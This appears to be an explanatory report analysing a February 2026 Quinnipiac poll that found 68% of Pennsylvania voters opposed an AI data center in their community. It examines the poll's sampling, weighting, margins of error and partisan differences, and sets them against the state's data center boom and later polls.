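# The 2026 Quinnipiac Poll on AI Data Centers in Pennsylvania Communities

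## What the poll asked and what Pennsylvania voters answered

Quinnipiac University interviewers polled 836 registered voters in Pennsylvania by telephone from 19 to 23 February 2026. Sixty-eight percent said they would oppose building an AI data center in their community, 20% said they would support it, and 12% gave no opinion. Opponents outnumbered supporters in each party group. The margin of error was plus or minus 4.7 percentage points, too small to change the finding that a majority opposed a local data center.

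In the year before the poll, technology and energy companies announced tens of billions of dollars of projects in Pennsylvania. Governor Josh Shapiro welcomed the projects, but residents of some townships started to fight them.

### What an AI data center is

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers for storing, processing and sending data. In an AI data center, the computers train and run AI systems. Training relies mainly on graphics processors, chips originally designed for video, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). These chips use a lot of power and turn it into heat, so the building needs a large electricity supply and heavy cooling. In the service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) estimate that roughly half of a data center's electricity runs the computing equipment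 and another 40% typically runs the cooling. They define a "hyperscale" data center as one with at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, though some cover a million square feet or more.

Data centers of all kinds used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024, and a Department of Energy study cited by Lawson and colleagues projects that they will use between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030. A township, though, has to deal with the load from a single site. *Exploring the Dynamics Surrounding Data Centers in Northeastern Pennsylvania* (2026), a study from The Institute, a regional research nonprofit, estimates that a typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. Pew Research Center reports that the International Energy Agency expects the larger ones now under construction to use 20 times as much.

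Water use is harder to estimate because it depends on how the operator cools the machines. Evaporative cooling consumes water, while air-cooled chillers use none but need more electricity. The Congressional Research Service quotes an estimate that a 100-megawatt site consumes about as much water a day as 2,600 households. The Institute gives 300,000 gallons a day as typical and five million for a large site, about what a town of 50,000 people uses. But it also cites a report on Virginia in which 83% of data centers used no more water than a large office building. Voters who expected heavy water use and voters who expected little could therefore both have been right, about different data centers. About 97% of the water that US data centers use on site comes from the same public water systems that supply homes.

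Amazon plans 15 buildings of 300,000 square feet each for its 1,200-acre campus (nearly two square miles) in Salem Township, in northeastern Pennsylvania. The Institute puts the capacity of each building at 48 megawatts, or 720 megawatts for the whole campus.

In exchange, a community gets construction work, a smaller number of permanent jobs, and some tax revenue. The Institute cites a 2017 calculation by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that a 165,000-square-foot data center supports 1,688 local jobs during its 18 to 24 months of construction and 157 a year once it is running. Both numbers include jobs that the spending supports at other local businesses, so fewer people would work at the data center itself. The Institute, whose underwriters include the electric utility PPL, stresses that the permanent jobs are skilled and well paid. But in *Data center tax break created to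 boost economy, add jobs in Pa* (Huangpu and Caruso, 2026), Kasia Tarczynska, who tracks subsidies at the research group Good Jobs First, says they are often in security, maintenance or administration, and often with a local contractor instead of the technology company.

The tax case for data centers rests on places such as Loudoun County, Virginia, where they brought in $875 million in 2024, 38% of the county's revenue, from 3% of its land. Pennsylvania communities have less to tax. Team PA's *EDCAI Roadmap* (2025) notes that land and buildings are taxable there, but the equipment inside is exempt from local property tax. Computing equipment makes up 73% of the initial cost of an average data center, according to the Chamber of Commerce. The state also waives its 6% sales tax on the equipment. Huangpu and Caruso report that the Shapiro administration estimated this waiver cost $41 million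 in the last fiscal year and expects it to cost $517 million in the year ending in mid-2031, for a total of about $2 billion by then.

### Why developers came to Pennsylvania

Data center developers came to Pennsylvania mostly for the power. The state is the country's second-largest producer of natural gas, and it has nuclear plants and old coal sites that developers can reuse. Penn State Extension's *Pennsylvania Data Centers* (2026) cites the restart of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to supply Microsoft and the conversion of a former coal plant at Homer City into an energy campus for AI. Pennsylvania is also close to Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, and has more space and lower costs. The Institute adds that the cool climate lets operators use outside air for part of the year. It also points to the fiber-optic lines that a $40 million program laid toward New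 York after the September 2001 attacks, so that banks could keep backup data in northeastern Pennsylvania. Axios' *Pennsylvania carves out space in data center race* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF was describing the state as "quickly emerging" as a major hub for gas-powered data centers.

Supporters and opponents of the tax break disagree about how much it matters. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told Huangpu and Caruso that repeal would turn investors away because most states offer something similar. State Representative Greg Vitali, a Democrat who wants to repeal it, replied, "They seem to be springing up just fine," suggesting that the industry no longer needs the help.

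Shapiro, a Democrat who took office in 2023, also offered faster permitting. In November 2024 he signed an executive order creating the PA Permit Fast Track Program, under which one state office coordinates the agencies that must approve a large project and posts the timetable online. The permits still get the usual review. He signed the order at Project Hazelnut, a data center campus on more than 1,300 acres near Hazleton that was expected to create over 900 permanent jobs, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office release *Governor Shapiro Visits Major Hazle Township Development Project*.

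The largest announcement followed on 9 June 2025, when Amazon said it would spend at least $20 billion on data center campuses in the state. The first two sites were Salem Township, beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant, and Falls Township in Bucks County, on the grounds of a former steel plant. Shapiro said that day that Pennsylvania was "all in on AI" (City & State PA, *Gov. Josh Shapiro’s new data center standards reflect new reality*, 2026). He called fast-track permitting "a big reason" for the deal, according to his office's *Shapiro Administration Cuts Wait Times for Permits and Licenses Even Further*. The official announcement, *Governor Josh Shapiro Announces Amazon Plans to Invest $20 Billion in Pennsylvania*, promised at least 1,250 permanent jobs, or about $16 million of investment per job. *The unknown costs of Amazon’s $20B promise to build 2 data centers* (Caruso and Huangpu,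 2025) reported at the time that nobody could yet say how the campuses would affect electricity prices or how much tax revenue the state would give up.

Republicans were just as keen. In July 2025 Senator Dave McCormick hosted a summit in Pittsburgh where he announced more than $90 billion of private investment in energy and AI. His office's *2025 Energy and Innovation Summit Fact Sheet* (2026) lists three campuses near Carlisle, totaling $15 billion and 1.3 gigawatts, and a $25 billion plan by the investment firm Blackstone for data centers and energy infrastructure in the northeast.

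Governor Josh Shapiro changed his tone in his budget address on 3 February 2026, 16 days before Quinnipiac's interviewers made their first call. He said that Pennsylvanians had "real concerns" about data centers, "and so do I." He proposed standards that would give developers faster permits and tax credits if they brought their own power, dealt openly with the community, hired locally and protected water, according to City & State PA's *PA lawmakers show bipartisan interest in standards for data centers* (2026). He still wanted data centers, and argued in the same speech that the country had to build them or risk control by "communist China," as WHYY's *Pa. Gov. Josh Shapiro wants more data centers* reported.

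Counts of the state's data center projects varied widely. *Pennsylvania's data center boom, by the numbers* (Huangpu, 2026) reports that a map maintained by Scranton native Emilia Doda showed 53 proposed and 52 active data centers in March 2026. On the first day of polling, the environmental group NRDC told a state advisory committee that 14 were in development, 11 of them hyperscale. NRDC's *Data Centers* (2026) also describes a small existing industry, with only two hyperscale sites and computers that needed about 1.1 gigawatts across all of the state's data centers.

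Measured in power, the plans were much larger. PPL, which delivers electricity in much of eastern and central Pennsylvania, counted about 25.2 gigawatts of data center projects in advanced stages in its territory, including about 5 gigawatts under construction. Its chief executive, Vincent Sorgi, told investment analysts that all of the projects had "a high probability of completion," Utility Dive reported. PPL has reason to be hopeful because it profits from growth, and there are good grounds for doubt. Lawson and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs analysis from May 2026 that expected only 50 to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to arrive on time. That August, Shapiro wrote in the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) that most proposals in the state were speculative, with no identified end user.

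Most poll respondents were therefore probably judging something they had heard about, and few could have lived beside a finished hyperscale campus.

### The question and how the result traveled

The interviewers asked, "Would you support or oppose building an AI data center in your community?" The 68% figure therefore reflects views on a data center in the respondent's own area, not on data centers in the state or the country as a whole.

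The data center question was the last of 19 that Quinnipiac published. The first 18 covered the governor's race, the state's politicians, Donald Trump, the economy, immigration, cellphones in schools, the minimum wage and marijuana. None mentioned AI, electricity bills or water, so the published questions gave people no argument for or against data centers before Quinnipiac asked about one.

The headline of the Quinnipiac University Poll's release, *Would Josh Shapiro Make a Good President?* (2026), led with the governor's prospects for 2028 and then presented a school cellphone ban as the thing voters agree on. Voters supported the ban by 71% to 20%. They opposed a local data center by almost as wide a margin, 68% to 20%, which exceeded the margin of support for a $15 minimum wage (66% to 29%). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Josh Shapiro’s presidential prospects and John Fetterman’s eye-popping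 numbers* (2026), a roundup of the poll's highlights, left out the data center result.

CBS News' *Quinnipiac poll takes pulse of Pennsylvania voters* gave the data center result more space and rounded it to "nearly 70% to 20%" against. The rounding changes the result by two points, well inside the margin of error, but the shortened figure omits the 12% who gave no opinion, more than half as many as the supporters. Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy told CBS that the finding was "a pretty big indictment" of something on its way. In the poll's release, he had summed up the voters' attitude as "Not in my backyard."

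That phrase usually describes people who accept something in general but oppose it near their homes. The poll cannot show that Pennsylvanians think this way, because it asked about AI data centers in their communities but not about AI data centers in general. Some of the 68% may have opposed them everywhere.

The question also did not measure how strongly respondents felt or ask for their reasons. They could support or oppose, so mild dislike counted the same as strong opposition. By contrast, the same poll offered four ratings for the state of the economy, from excellent to poor. The question also left respondents to interpret "your community" and "AI data center" for themselves. In Pennsylvania, an AI data center could mean a single building or the campus of up to 35 buildings that a developer had proposed on 1,000 acres in Lackawanna County.

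The question also didn't mention any benefits or drawbacks. A real proposal comes with a promise of jobs and tax revenue, and often with warnings from opponents about bills, noise and wells. The promised benefits might have raised support, and the warnings might have lowered it. The 68% figure is therefore a fair measure of people's initial views, but a weaker guide to how they would respond to a particular developer's offer.

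### Who ran the poll and whom it describes

The Quinnipiac University Poll is part of the university's marketing and communications office and is fully funded by the university. No party, developer or campaign group commissioned the question. A marketing professor started the poll in 1988 as a class project. Doug Schwartz, a political scientist who specialized in survey research, has directed it since 1994. Malloy joined the poll from television news.

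All 836 respondents told the interviewer they were registered to vote in Pennsylvania. Quinnipiac did not limit its sample to likely voters, the people a pollster judges likely to take part in a coming election, so its 68% includes people who would not vote that November. Opposition among likely voters would have been higher than 68% if opponents of data centers were more likely to vote than supporters, and lower if they were less likely to. The poll also leaves out adults who are not registered, although they too could live near a data center.

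## How the poll was taken and how precise its figures are

Quinnipiac published only the answers of registered voters, but its interviewers also question unregistered adults because it weights its sample to census figures, which describe all adults. Weighting means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the population. Quinnipiac weights the full adult sample first and then reports on the people who said they were registered, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* page.

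That page covers Quinnipiac's polls in general. The closest detailed accounts for Pennsylvania are the methodology sheets for Quinnipiac's September 2025 and July 2026 polls (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025, 2026). The sampling steps are the same in both, so Quinnipiac very probably followed them in February too, but the weighting changed between the two.

### From random phone numbers to 836 voters

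Quinnipiac buys its phone numbers from Dynata, a company that sells survey samples. Dynata generates the numbers at random, a method called random digit dialing. Unlisted numbers can therefore come up, and nobody can volunteer, as they can in an opt-in poll. Bravo Group's *Morning Scrapple Methodology* describes one such opt-in poll, a Pennsylvania survey that recruits voters partly through social media advertisements, which people with strong feelings may be more likely to click. Bravo Group therefore gives no traditional margin of error for that survey.

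Quinnipiac calls random phone numbers that aren't linked to names, so it relies on respondents to say whether they are registered to vote. Fox News (2026) avoids this by drawing its respondents from a national list of registered voters, but some voters' phone numbers on such a list are missing or out of date.

Quinnipiac's interviewers call both landlines and cell phones, because calling only landlines would miss most younger adults and calling only cell phones would miss the mostly older people who have just a landline. In July, 766 of the 895 interviews were on cell phones. Someone with both kinds of phone has two chances of getting a call, so Quinnipiac adjusts the mix of landline-only, cell-only and dual users to match estimates from the federal National Health Interview Survey.

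When someone answers a landline, the interviewer asks for the adult in the household who has the next birthday. Otherwise, the sample would include too many of the people who usually answer their household's phone. Birthdays are unrelated to politics or to being at home, so this method comes close to picking an adult at random.

The interviewers call from 5 to 9 p.m. on weekdays, with extra hours on weekends, and try an unanswered number at least three times. Calling each number only once would skew the poll toward people who are often at home. The February calls ran from a Thursday to a Monday, including the weekend. Live interviewers make all the calls and leave messages saying who they are and that they will call back, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The messages may persuade some people who ignore unknown numbers to take part.

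The poll probably missed voters who speak only Spanish, including some in Hazleton, close to the Project Hazelnut campus. Quinnipiac's general page lists interviews in Spanish, but both Pennsylvania sheets describe interviews in English only. This assumes that the February interviews were also in English only.

Some groups answer polls more than others, so Quinnipiac then weights the responses to make the sample match the population on county, gender, age, education and race together. For example, if college graduates are 35% of adults but 50% of the people who complete an interview, each graduate counts as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3. Weighting by county is especially useful for the local question, since developers have concentrated their projects in certain parts of the state and residents there may think differently.

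### Whether Quinnipiac weighted the February sample by party

Census weights can correct only for the characteristics they include. If Democrats are more willing to talk to a pollster than Republicans of the same age, sex, race, education and county, a sample can match the census and still have too many Democrats. Some pollsters therefore also weight by party identification or by how people voted in the last presidential election. Earlier research on past-vote weighting was discouraging, but studies in May 2025 found that it tends to improve accuracy or at least does no harm, according to Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote*.

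Quinnipiac began weighting by party identification and the 2024 presidential result at some point between its September 2025 and July 2026 Pennsylvania polls. The September methodology sheet lists only census characteristics. The July sheet adds the other two, with party identification targets taken from Quinnipiac's own recent polls. A national poll that spring had already used both (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

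Quinnipiac's release for the February poll does not mention weighting, and a search found no methodology sheet for the poll. It is therefore unknown whether Quinnipiac weighted the sample by party and past vote.

The results weakly suggest that, in February, Quinnipiac had not yet started adjusting its samples to match the party balance in its recent polls. The release gives answers for Republicans, Democrats, independents and everyone combined, which makes it possible to estimate the size of each group. Republicans made up about 31% of the February sample and Democrats about 36%. In Quinnipiac's September poll of adults the parties were almost even, at 34% and 33%, and in July both were at 34%. If Quinnipiac had adjusted the February sample to match those polls, the parties would probably have been closer to even. However, rounding makes the estimate imprecise, and Quinnipiac does not publish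 its targets.

The answer makes little difference to the data center result. Giving the February party groups the sizes they had in July changes the result from 68% opposed and 20% in support to about 67% and 21%. The polling analyst Morris (2026), in *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, found that updating the party targets in a midterm election poll changed the Democratic lead by a similar amount, about two points. No mix of the three groups could put supporters ahead, because even Republicans, the least opposed, were against a local data center by 25 points.

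### What the 4.7-point margin means

The margin of error is how far chance in drawing the sample could move a percentage, at 95% confidence. If Quinnipiac had drawn a hundred samples the same way in the same week, about 95 of them should have given a percentage within that margin of the figure for all registered voters.

The textbook formula assumes a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally:

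margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave an answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of an estimate that takes in 95% of the possible results. Pollsters usually publish the margin for p = 0.5, where it is largest. For 836 people that gives:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 836) = 0.034, or 3.4 points

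Quinnipiac's published margin is 4.7 points because it includes the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of a poll's estimates. Variance goes with the square of the margin, so the design effect follows from the two figures (3.39 is the 3.4 above before rounding):

design effect = (4.7 / 3.39)² ≈ 1.92

effective sample size = 836 / 1.92 ≈ 435

The effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. Weighting and sample design reduced the February poll's effective sample size to just over half its actual number of respondents.

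Weighting corrects a poll's sample but makes its results less precise, because a few unusual people among the heavily weighted respondents can shift the result. A common estimate of this loss of precision, called the design effect, multiplies the number of respondents by the sum of their squared weights, then divides by the square of the sum of the weights. If a tenth of the respondents count six times as much as everyone else, the design effect is 2. Pollsters accept this loss because the sample would otherwise be biased, which more interviews would not fix.

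Not every published margin includes the design effect. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2020) reported a margin of 3.4 points for 849 Pennsylvania voters in February 2020, nearly the same number of people as in 2026. That is the margin the textbook formula gives, with no allowance for weighting. The margin published in 2026 is much larger, but at least part of the difference comes from how the margins were reported rather than from a loss of precision.

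| Quinnipiac poll in Pennsylvania | Respondents | Textbook margin | Published margin | Implied design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 849 voters | 3.4 | 3.4 | not included | not known |
| September 2025 | 1,727 adults | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | about 940 |
| February 2026 | 836 voters | 3.4 | 4.7 | 1.9 | about 435 |
| July 2026 | 895 voters | 3.3 | 4.3 | 1.7 | about 520 |

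The February 2026 poll's design effect was slightly higher than those of the polls before and after it, but not unusual. The calculations that follow are approximate because Quinnipiac publishes only one margin of error per poll, while the true design effect varies somewhat by question.

For the 68% who opposed a local data center, the margin is a little smaller than the published one, since 68% is some way from 50%:

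1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 435) = 0.044, or 4.4 points

The share of all registered voters who would have said "oppose" was therefore probably between 64% and 72%. The same calculation for the 20% in favor gives a margin of error of 3.8 points, or a range of about 16% to 24%.

The lead of opposition over support needs a different formula. The two shares come from the same people, so a sample that happens to include too many opponents will tend to include too few supporters, and the errors add up. With p₁ for the share opposed and p₂ for the share in support:

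margin on the lead = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

1.96 × √((0.68 + 0.20 − 0.48²) / 435) = 0.076, or 7.6 points

On the exact formula, the lead was probably between 40 and 56 points. It is more than six times its own margin of error, so random sampling error cannot plausibly account for it. The common shortcut of doubling the published margin would give 9.4 points, which overstates the uncertainty in a result this lopsided. The shortcut works for a close race between two candidates with hardly anyone undecided.

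The margins for party groups are wider, because each group is only a part of the sample.

### People who did not answer

Most people who get a call from a pollster do not take part, but the formulas treat those who complete an interview as a random draw from all voters, apart from the adjustments for weighting. Quinnipiac gives no response rate in either Pennsylvania sheet, but AP-NORC's *January 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives figures for a careful national survey from the same winter, which drew on a standing panel and paid people a small sum for taking part. About 25% of the households invited to the panel had joined, and 28% of the members selected for the survey completed it, so the overall response rate was at most 7%. Quinnipiac's interviewers call strangers in the evening, so its rate is unlikely to be much higher.

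A low response rate doesn't bias a poll if the people who answer have the same views as those who don't. If voters were really tied at 44% each, with 12% undecided, opponents of data centers would have had to take part 3.4 times as often as supporters to produce February's 68% to 20% result (68 divided by 20). For example, if 3% of supporters completed the interview, more than 10% of opponents would have had to. This difference would also have to exist among people of the same age, sex, race, education and county, or the weighting would have removed some of it.

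A gap like that has no obvious cause. The poll asked about data centers last, so people who hung up at the start didn't know the question was coming. Views on data centers could therefore have affected who took part only indirectly, through something like party or interest in politics. If the poll had been introduced as a survey about data centers, it might well have attracted people who were angry about them.

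Elections offer a check on this kind of error because their results include people who did not answer the poll. Quinnipiac's record is good but not perfect. Ballotpedia's *Quinnipiac University Poll* lists a final 2008 poll with Barack Obama ten points ahead in Pennsylvania, which he won by about ten. In late October 2020, Quinnipiac had Joe Biden seven points ahead there, and he won by just over one. Van Zandt (2024), in *Quinnipiac Poll*, reports that Silver Bulletin, which grades pollsters on past accuracy, gives Quinnipiac a B+. Van Zandt puts the pollster's average lean at no more than about one point toward Democrats.

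The most recent test of Quinnipiac's polling was the 2026 governor's race. Its October poll, *PA Governor's Race* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), had Shapiro leading the Republican Stacy Garrity by 59% to 34% among likely voters. He won comfortably in November, but Garrity had been a long shot from the start (Couloumbis and White, 2026, *Democrat Josh Shapiro Easily Secures Second Term as Pennsylvania Governor*), so almost any poll would have picked the winner.

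The 2020 polling error of about six points is a more useful comparison. An error would have to be eight times that size to erase the data center lead.

### The question and the answers people gave

No statewide vote on data centers has taken place, so the poll's answers can't be checked against election results. Even a perfect sample could produce misleading answers if the question steered people or if they had no real opinion. For the opposition's lead to become a tie, 24% of respondents would have to switch from "oppose" to "support," which is more than a third of all opponents. Changes in wording sometimes have large effects, and other pollsters' questions about data centers give a better idea of how large. But Quinnipiac's neutral wording is unlikely to have moved that many people.

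The order of the questions is also unlikely to explain the result. Quinnipiac numbers its questions in the order interviewers ask them and sometimes holds a few back for a later release. The February questions are numbered 1 to 19 without a gap, so no unpublished question about electricity bills or AI came earlier. The three questions just before it, on cellphones, the minimum wage and marijuana, also asked people whether they supported or opposed something, and each time a majority said "support." If respondents had fallen into the habit of saying "support," it would have raised support for data centers.

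Opinions formed on the spot are a more serious worry. Only 12% of voters gave no opinion on a local data center, but some of the other 88% may not have thought about it before the call. People often answer questions about subjects they know little about. In the same poll, 66% said they hadn't heard enough about Garrity to have an opinion of her, yet 92% chose between her and Shapiro for governor. In that case, they could rely on the party labels. The interviewers also offered "haven't you heard enough" as an answer when they asked about Garrity, but offered nothing like it on data centers.

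Voters were willing to give no opinion when they couldn't answer a question about data centers. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in July that 42% had no opinion on how Shapiro was handling AI data centers in the state, while only 10% had none on building one in their community. They evidently found the local question much easier, though that could be because it takes less knowledge.

Even if many people in February simply guessed, guesses that split evenly would have added equally to both sides and could not have produced the opposition's lead. Only 20% of the sample chose "support," so at most 20% guessed that way and another 20% guessed "oppose." In that extreme case, 48% really were opposed and nobody really was in favor. A shared gut reaction could have produced the lead, such as a dislike of anything with "AI" in its name or of large buildings nearby. Such a reaction might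 fade once people learned more or heard a developer's offer, but it had not faded by July, when 74% of a new sample said they were opposed.

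## How far the parties agree

CBS News reported that voters were against a local data center "with all political parties in agreement." That could mean that opponents outnumber supporters in each party, that a majority of each party is opposed, or that the parties are equally opposed. In February, opponents clearly outnumbered supporters in every group. Most Republicans were probably opposed, but Democrats were far more opposed than Republicans.

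Quinnipiac asked the local question again in July, in the same words:

| Group | Oppose, Feb. | Support, Feb. | No opinion, Feb. | Oppose, July | Support, July | No opinion, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 53% | 28% | 19% | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Independents | 67% | 22% | 11% | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Democrats | 81% | 12% | 7% | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| Men | 61% | 29% | 10% | 68% | 22% | 10% |
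| Women | 75% | 11% | 15% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The party groups are made up of people who told the interviewer that they consider themselves Republicans, Democrats or independents, whatever their party registration.

### The Republican majority in February

Quinnipiac gives margins of error for party groups only on request, according to the July methodology sheet from Quinnipiac University (2026), so the February margins have to be estimates. Suppose Republicans were a third of the sample, and weighting cost them as much precision as it cost everyone else. Their effective sample size was then a third of 435, or 145, and the margin on the 53% who were opposed is:

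1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 145) = 0.081, or about 8 points

Probably between 45% and 61% of Republican voters were opposed. If exactly half had been opposed, a sample of this size would still have shown at least 53% opposed nearly a quarter of the time.

The lead for opposition among Republicans is much more certain. It was 25 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so opponents probably led by at least 11. If Republicans were only 31% of the sample, as their answers suggest, both margins of error grow by about half a point or less, and the conclusions stay the same.

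Nearly one in five Republicans gave no opinion, compared with one in 14 Democrats. If all of those Republicans had been in favor, Republican opponents in the sample would still have outnumbered supporters by 53% to 47%. Among people who gave an opinion, 65% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats were opposed, so part of the difference between the parties comes from Republicans who gave no opinion.

Most of the difference remains, though. Democrats and Republicans are separate groups of people, so the margin on the 28-point gap between them combines the sampling error of each:

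1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 145 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 145) = 0.103, or about 10 points

The true gap was probably between 18 and 38 points, far too large to be due to chance. Independents fell in between. Their margin was about 9 points, so a majority of them were almost certainly opposed.

Quinnipiac's Tim Malloy acknowledged the gap but told CBS News that the parties were "pretty close to each other on this." He was right relative to the other policy questions in the Quinnipiac University Poll, where only the school cellphone ban had a smaller gap between the parties, at 14 points. Democrats and Republicans were 63 points apart in their support for a $15 minimum wage, 78 points apart on a pathway to legal status for undocumented immigrants, and 40 points apart on legal marijuana. Most Republicans disagreed with most Democrats on all three.

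### Whether Republican opposition grew by July

Quinnipiac University's *44% of Voters Say They Are Financially Worse Off* (2026) reported that 64% of Republicans opposed AI data centers in their communities. The margin of error was about 7 points, so by July a Republican majority against them was no longer in doubt.

It is less clear whether Republicans changed their minds. Their opposition rose 11 points, from 53% to 64%, which is about the margin of error for a change between two samples of this size, so the rise is at the edge of what chance could produce. Quinnipiac may also have changed its weighting between the two polls, which could have slightly altered the mix of people in each party group. Republican opposition probably grew, but these two polls are weak evidence of how much.

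If opposition among Republicans grew, the new opponents seem to have come mostly from people who had no opinion before. The share of Republicans with no opinion fell from 19% to 10%, while support barely moved, from 28% to 25%. Among independents, the share with no opinion stayed about the same, but support halved, from 22% to 11%. These figures compare two different sets of people, so they can't show how any individual's view changed.

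News coverage may have helped people decide. In July, among voters who were not following data center news closely, 60% opposed a local data center and a quarter had no opinion. Among those following it very closely, 86% were opposed and only 2% had no opinion. But people who already disliked data centers may also have been more likely to follow the news about them.

Democrats' views hardly changed, and their gap with Republicans narrowed from 28 points to 18. The narrowing could be due to chance, but the remaining 18-point gap is twice its margin of error. When asked which issues were important to their vote for governor, 51% of Democrats and 44% of independents included AI data centers, compared with 34% of Republicans.

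### Why Republicans divide on general questions

The parties disagree when asked about data centers in the state or the country as a whole. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026) reports that just over half of Republicans supported building AI data centers in the United States in an August poll of likely voters for the Inquirer, the New York Times and Siena University. *Buried in New PA Poll* (2026), from the gas industry publication Marcellus Drilling News, gives the split as 51% to 42%.

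That result is too close to establish a Republican majority in favor. The Philadelphia Inquirer published margins of error of 5.6 points for Democrats, 6.7 for independents and 6.6 for Republicans. Even these look too small, because they apparently leave out the design effect. They match what the textbook formula gives for groups of about 306, 214 and 220 people, which add up to nearly all of the 760 respondents. Using the published margins, the nine-point lead for support among Republicans has a margin of error of about 13 points.

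In October the Quinnipiac University Poll asked likely voters whether, considering the costs and benefits, AI data centers in Pennsylvania would do more good than harm. Republicans split almost evenly, with 44% expecting more good and 40% more harm. Democrats expected more harm by 80% to 11%, and independents by 72% to 20%. Democrats and Republicans were 40 points apart on harm, more than twice their July gap on the local question.

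Timing does not explain the contrast, because local opposition was still high in August. In the same week as the Inquirer poll, 79% of registered voters opposed a data center in their community (Yost, 2026, *Franklin & Marshall College Poll Release*). Yost's summary does not split that figure by party, but 208 of the 501 people interviewed were registered Republicans. Even if every Democrat and independent had been opposed, about 49% of the Republicans would also have had to be opposed for the total to reach 79%. If 90% of the others were opposed, a little under two-thirds of Republicans would have been opposed, much as in July. Weighting would shift these figures somewhat.

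The August and October general questions were also asked only of likely voters, which could explain some of the difference but not all of it. If three-quarters of registered Republicans were likely voters and 42% of those were opposed, as in the August poll, even unanimous opposition among the remaining quarter would bring the total to less than 57%, below July's 64%.

Location clearly affects the answers. In November 2025, Emerson College Polling asked the same Pennsylvania adults about data centers in the state and then about data centers in or near their community. Opposition was seven points higher on the second question and support was four points lower, a swing of 11 points. Among Republicans, the difference between July's local question and August's general question was 48 points, from a 39-point lead for opposition to a nine-point lead for support. Location would explain less than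 a quarter of that gap if Republicans in the Emerson poll moved only as much as everyone else, and about two-thirds if they accounted for the whole swing. Emerson may also have understated the effect, because people who hear two similar questions in a row often try to answer consistently.

Some Republicans evidently opposed a data center near them but supported building them in the country. If the July and August samples represent the same population of Republicans, and few changed their minds in between, 64% held the first view and 51% the second. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of Republicans must have held both views, give or take about ten points for sampling error. Malloy's phrase "Not in my backyard" fits these voters better than it fits Democrats, about as many of whom expected data centers to harm the state (80%) as opposed one nearby (82%).

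A question about the whole country also raises considerations, such as competition with other countries, that a question about one's own community does not. Steven Keenan, a 60-year-old Republican from Ridley Township who wants more data centers in Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer, "We're in a race with other countries that we want to dominate." A voter can want the United States to win that race without wanting to live beside a data center. A more favorable view of AI among Republicans is a less likely explanation, since in July only 19% of them viewed it favorably, compared with 22% of Democrats. The parties differ far more on climate change, which 66% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans called important to their vote. Energy costs mattered about equally to both (52% and 51%).

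Party loyalty may also have played a part. Shapiro signed his order restricting data centers on 18 August, during the Inquirer poll, and some Republicans may have warmed to the industry once a Democratic governor turned against it. Keenan said the governor's shift confirmed his support for Garrity. But Garrity had also called for a temporary pause on all data center development, so Republicans had no clear signal from their own candidate. Loyalty is clearer in answers to questions that name a politician. In July, Democrats approved of Shapiro's handling of data centers by 40% to 24%, even though 82% of them opposed having one nearby. Republicans disapproved by 42% to 14%, and independents by 34% to 20%.

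*Most Pennsylvanians Want Data Center Development Paused, Strongly Regulated, or Discouraged Altogether* (Alvino Young, 2026) describes another survey that complicates the pattern. In August, the Ohio River Valley Institute, a think tank that promotes clean energy, asked adults what the state should do about data centers. Views were fairly consistent across political ideology, and only 4% of respondents wanted to encourage more development. However, the other three choices were a moratorium, stronger regulation and discouraging development, so a conservative who wanted data centers under strict rules would have counted among those who wanted limits.

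The other is a national Politico/Public First poll, which asked about data centers within three miles of people's homes. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that 33% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters were opposed, compared with 53% of Kamala Harris's. Asking about local data centers therefore does not always find a majority of voters on the right opposed. The 20-point gap is close to Pennsylvania's in July, but opposition in the national poll was much lower on both sides. By contrast, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans nationally opposed new data centers in their area that summer.

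### Women, men and younger voters

In February, 75% of women and 61% of men opposed a local data center. If each sex was half the sample, the margin of error on that 14-point gap is about 9 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It was similar in July, at 12 points. In both polls, men were more than twice as likely as women to support a local data center, though most men were opposed.

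Women in Pennsylvania lean more Democratic than men, but that explains only a small part of the gap in their views on data centers. In February, women wanted Democrats to control the US House by 56% to 38%, while men preferred Republicans by 48% to 42%. If men and women with the same politics had the same views on data centers, the gap would be only three or four points.

Views of AI itself may explain more of the difference between men and women. In July, 29% of men and 16% of women had a favorable opinion of AI, a wider gap than the one between the parties. The difference does not seem to depend on having a data center nearby, because Emerson found in November 2025 that 48% of men and 29% of women supported data centers in Pennsylvania as a whole. In the Ohio River Valley Institute's survey, however, women were only slightly more likely than men to oppose construction in the state.

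Quinnipiac did not publish its data center results by age, so the best evidence on age is the general question in the Inquirer's August poll. Opposition fell with age but stayed above 50% in every group. It was 83% among likely voters aged 18 to 29 and 71% among those aged 30 to 44. The 83% is a rough figure, with a margin of error of at least 8 points if the youngest group was a tenth of the sample, but even allowing for that it is well above the 62% for all likely voters.

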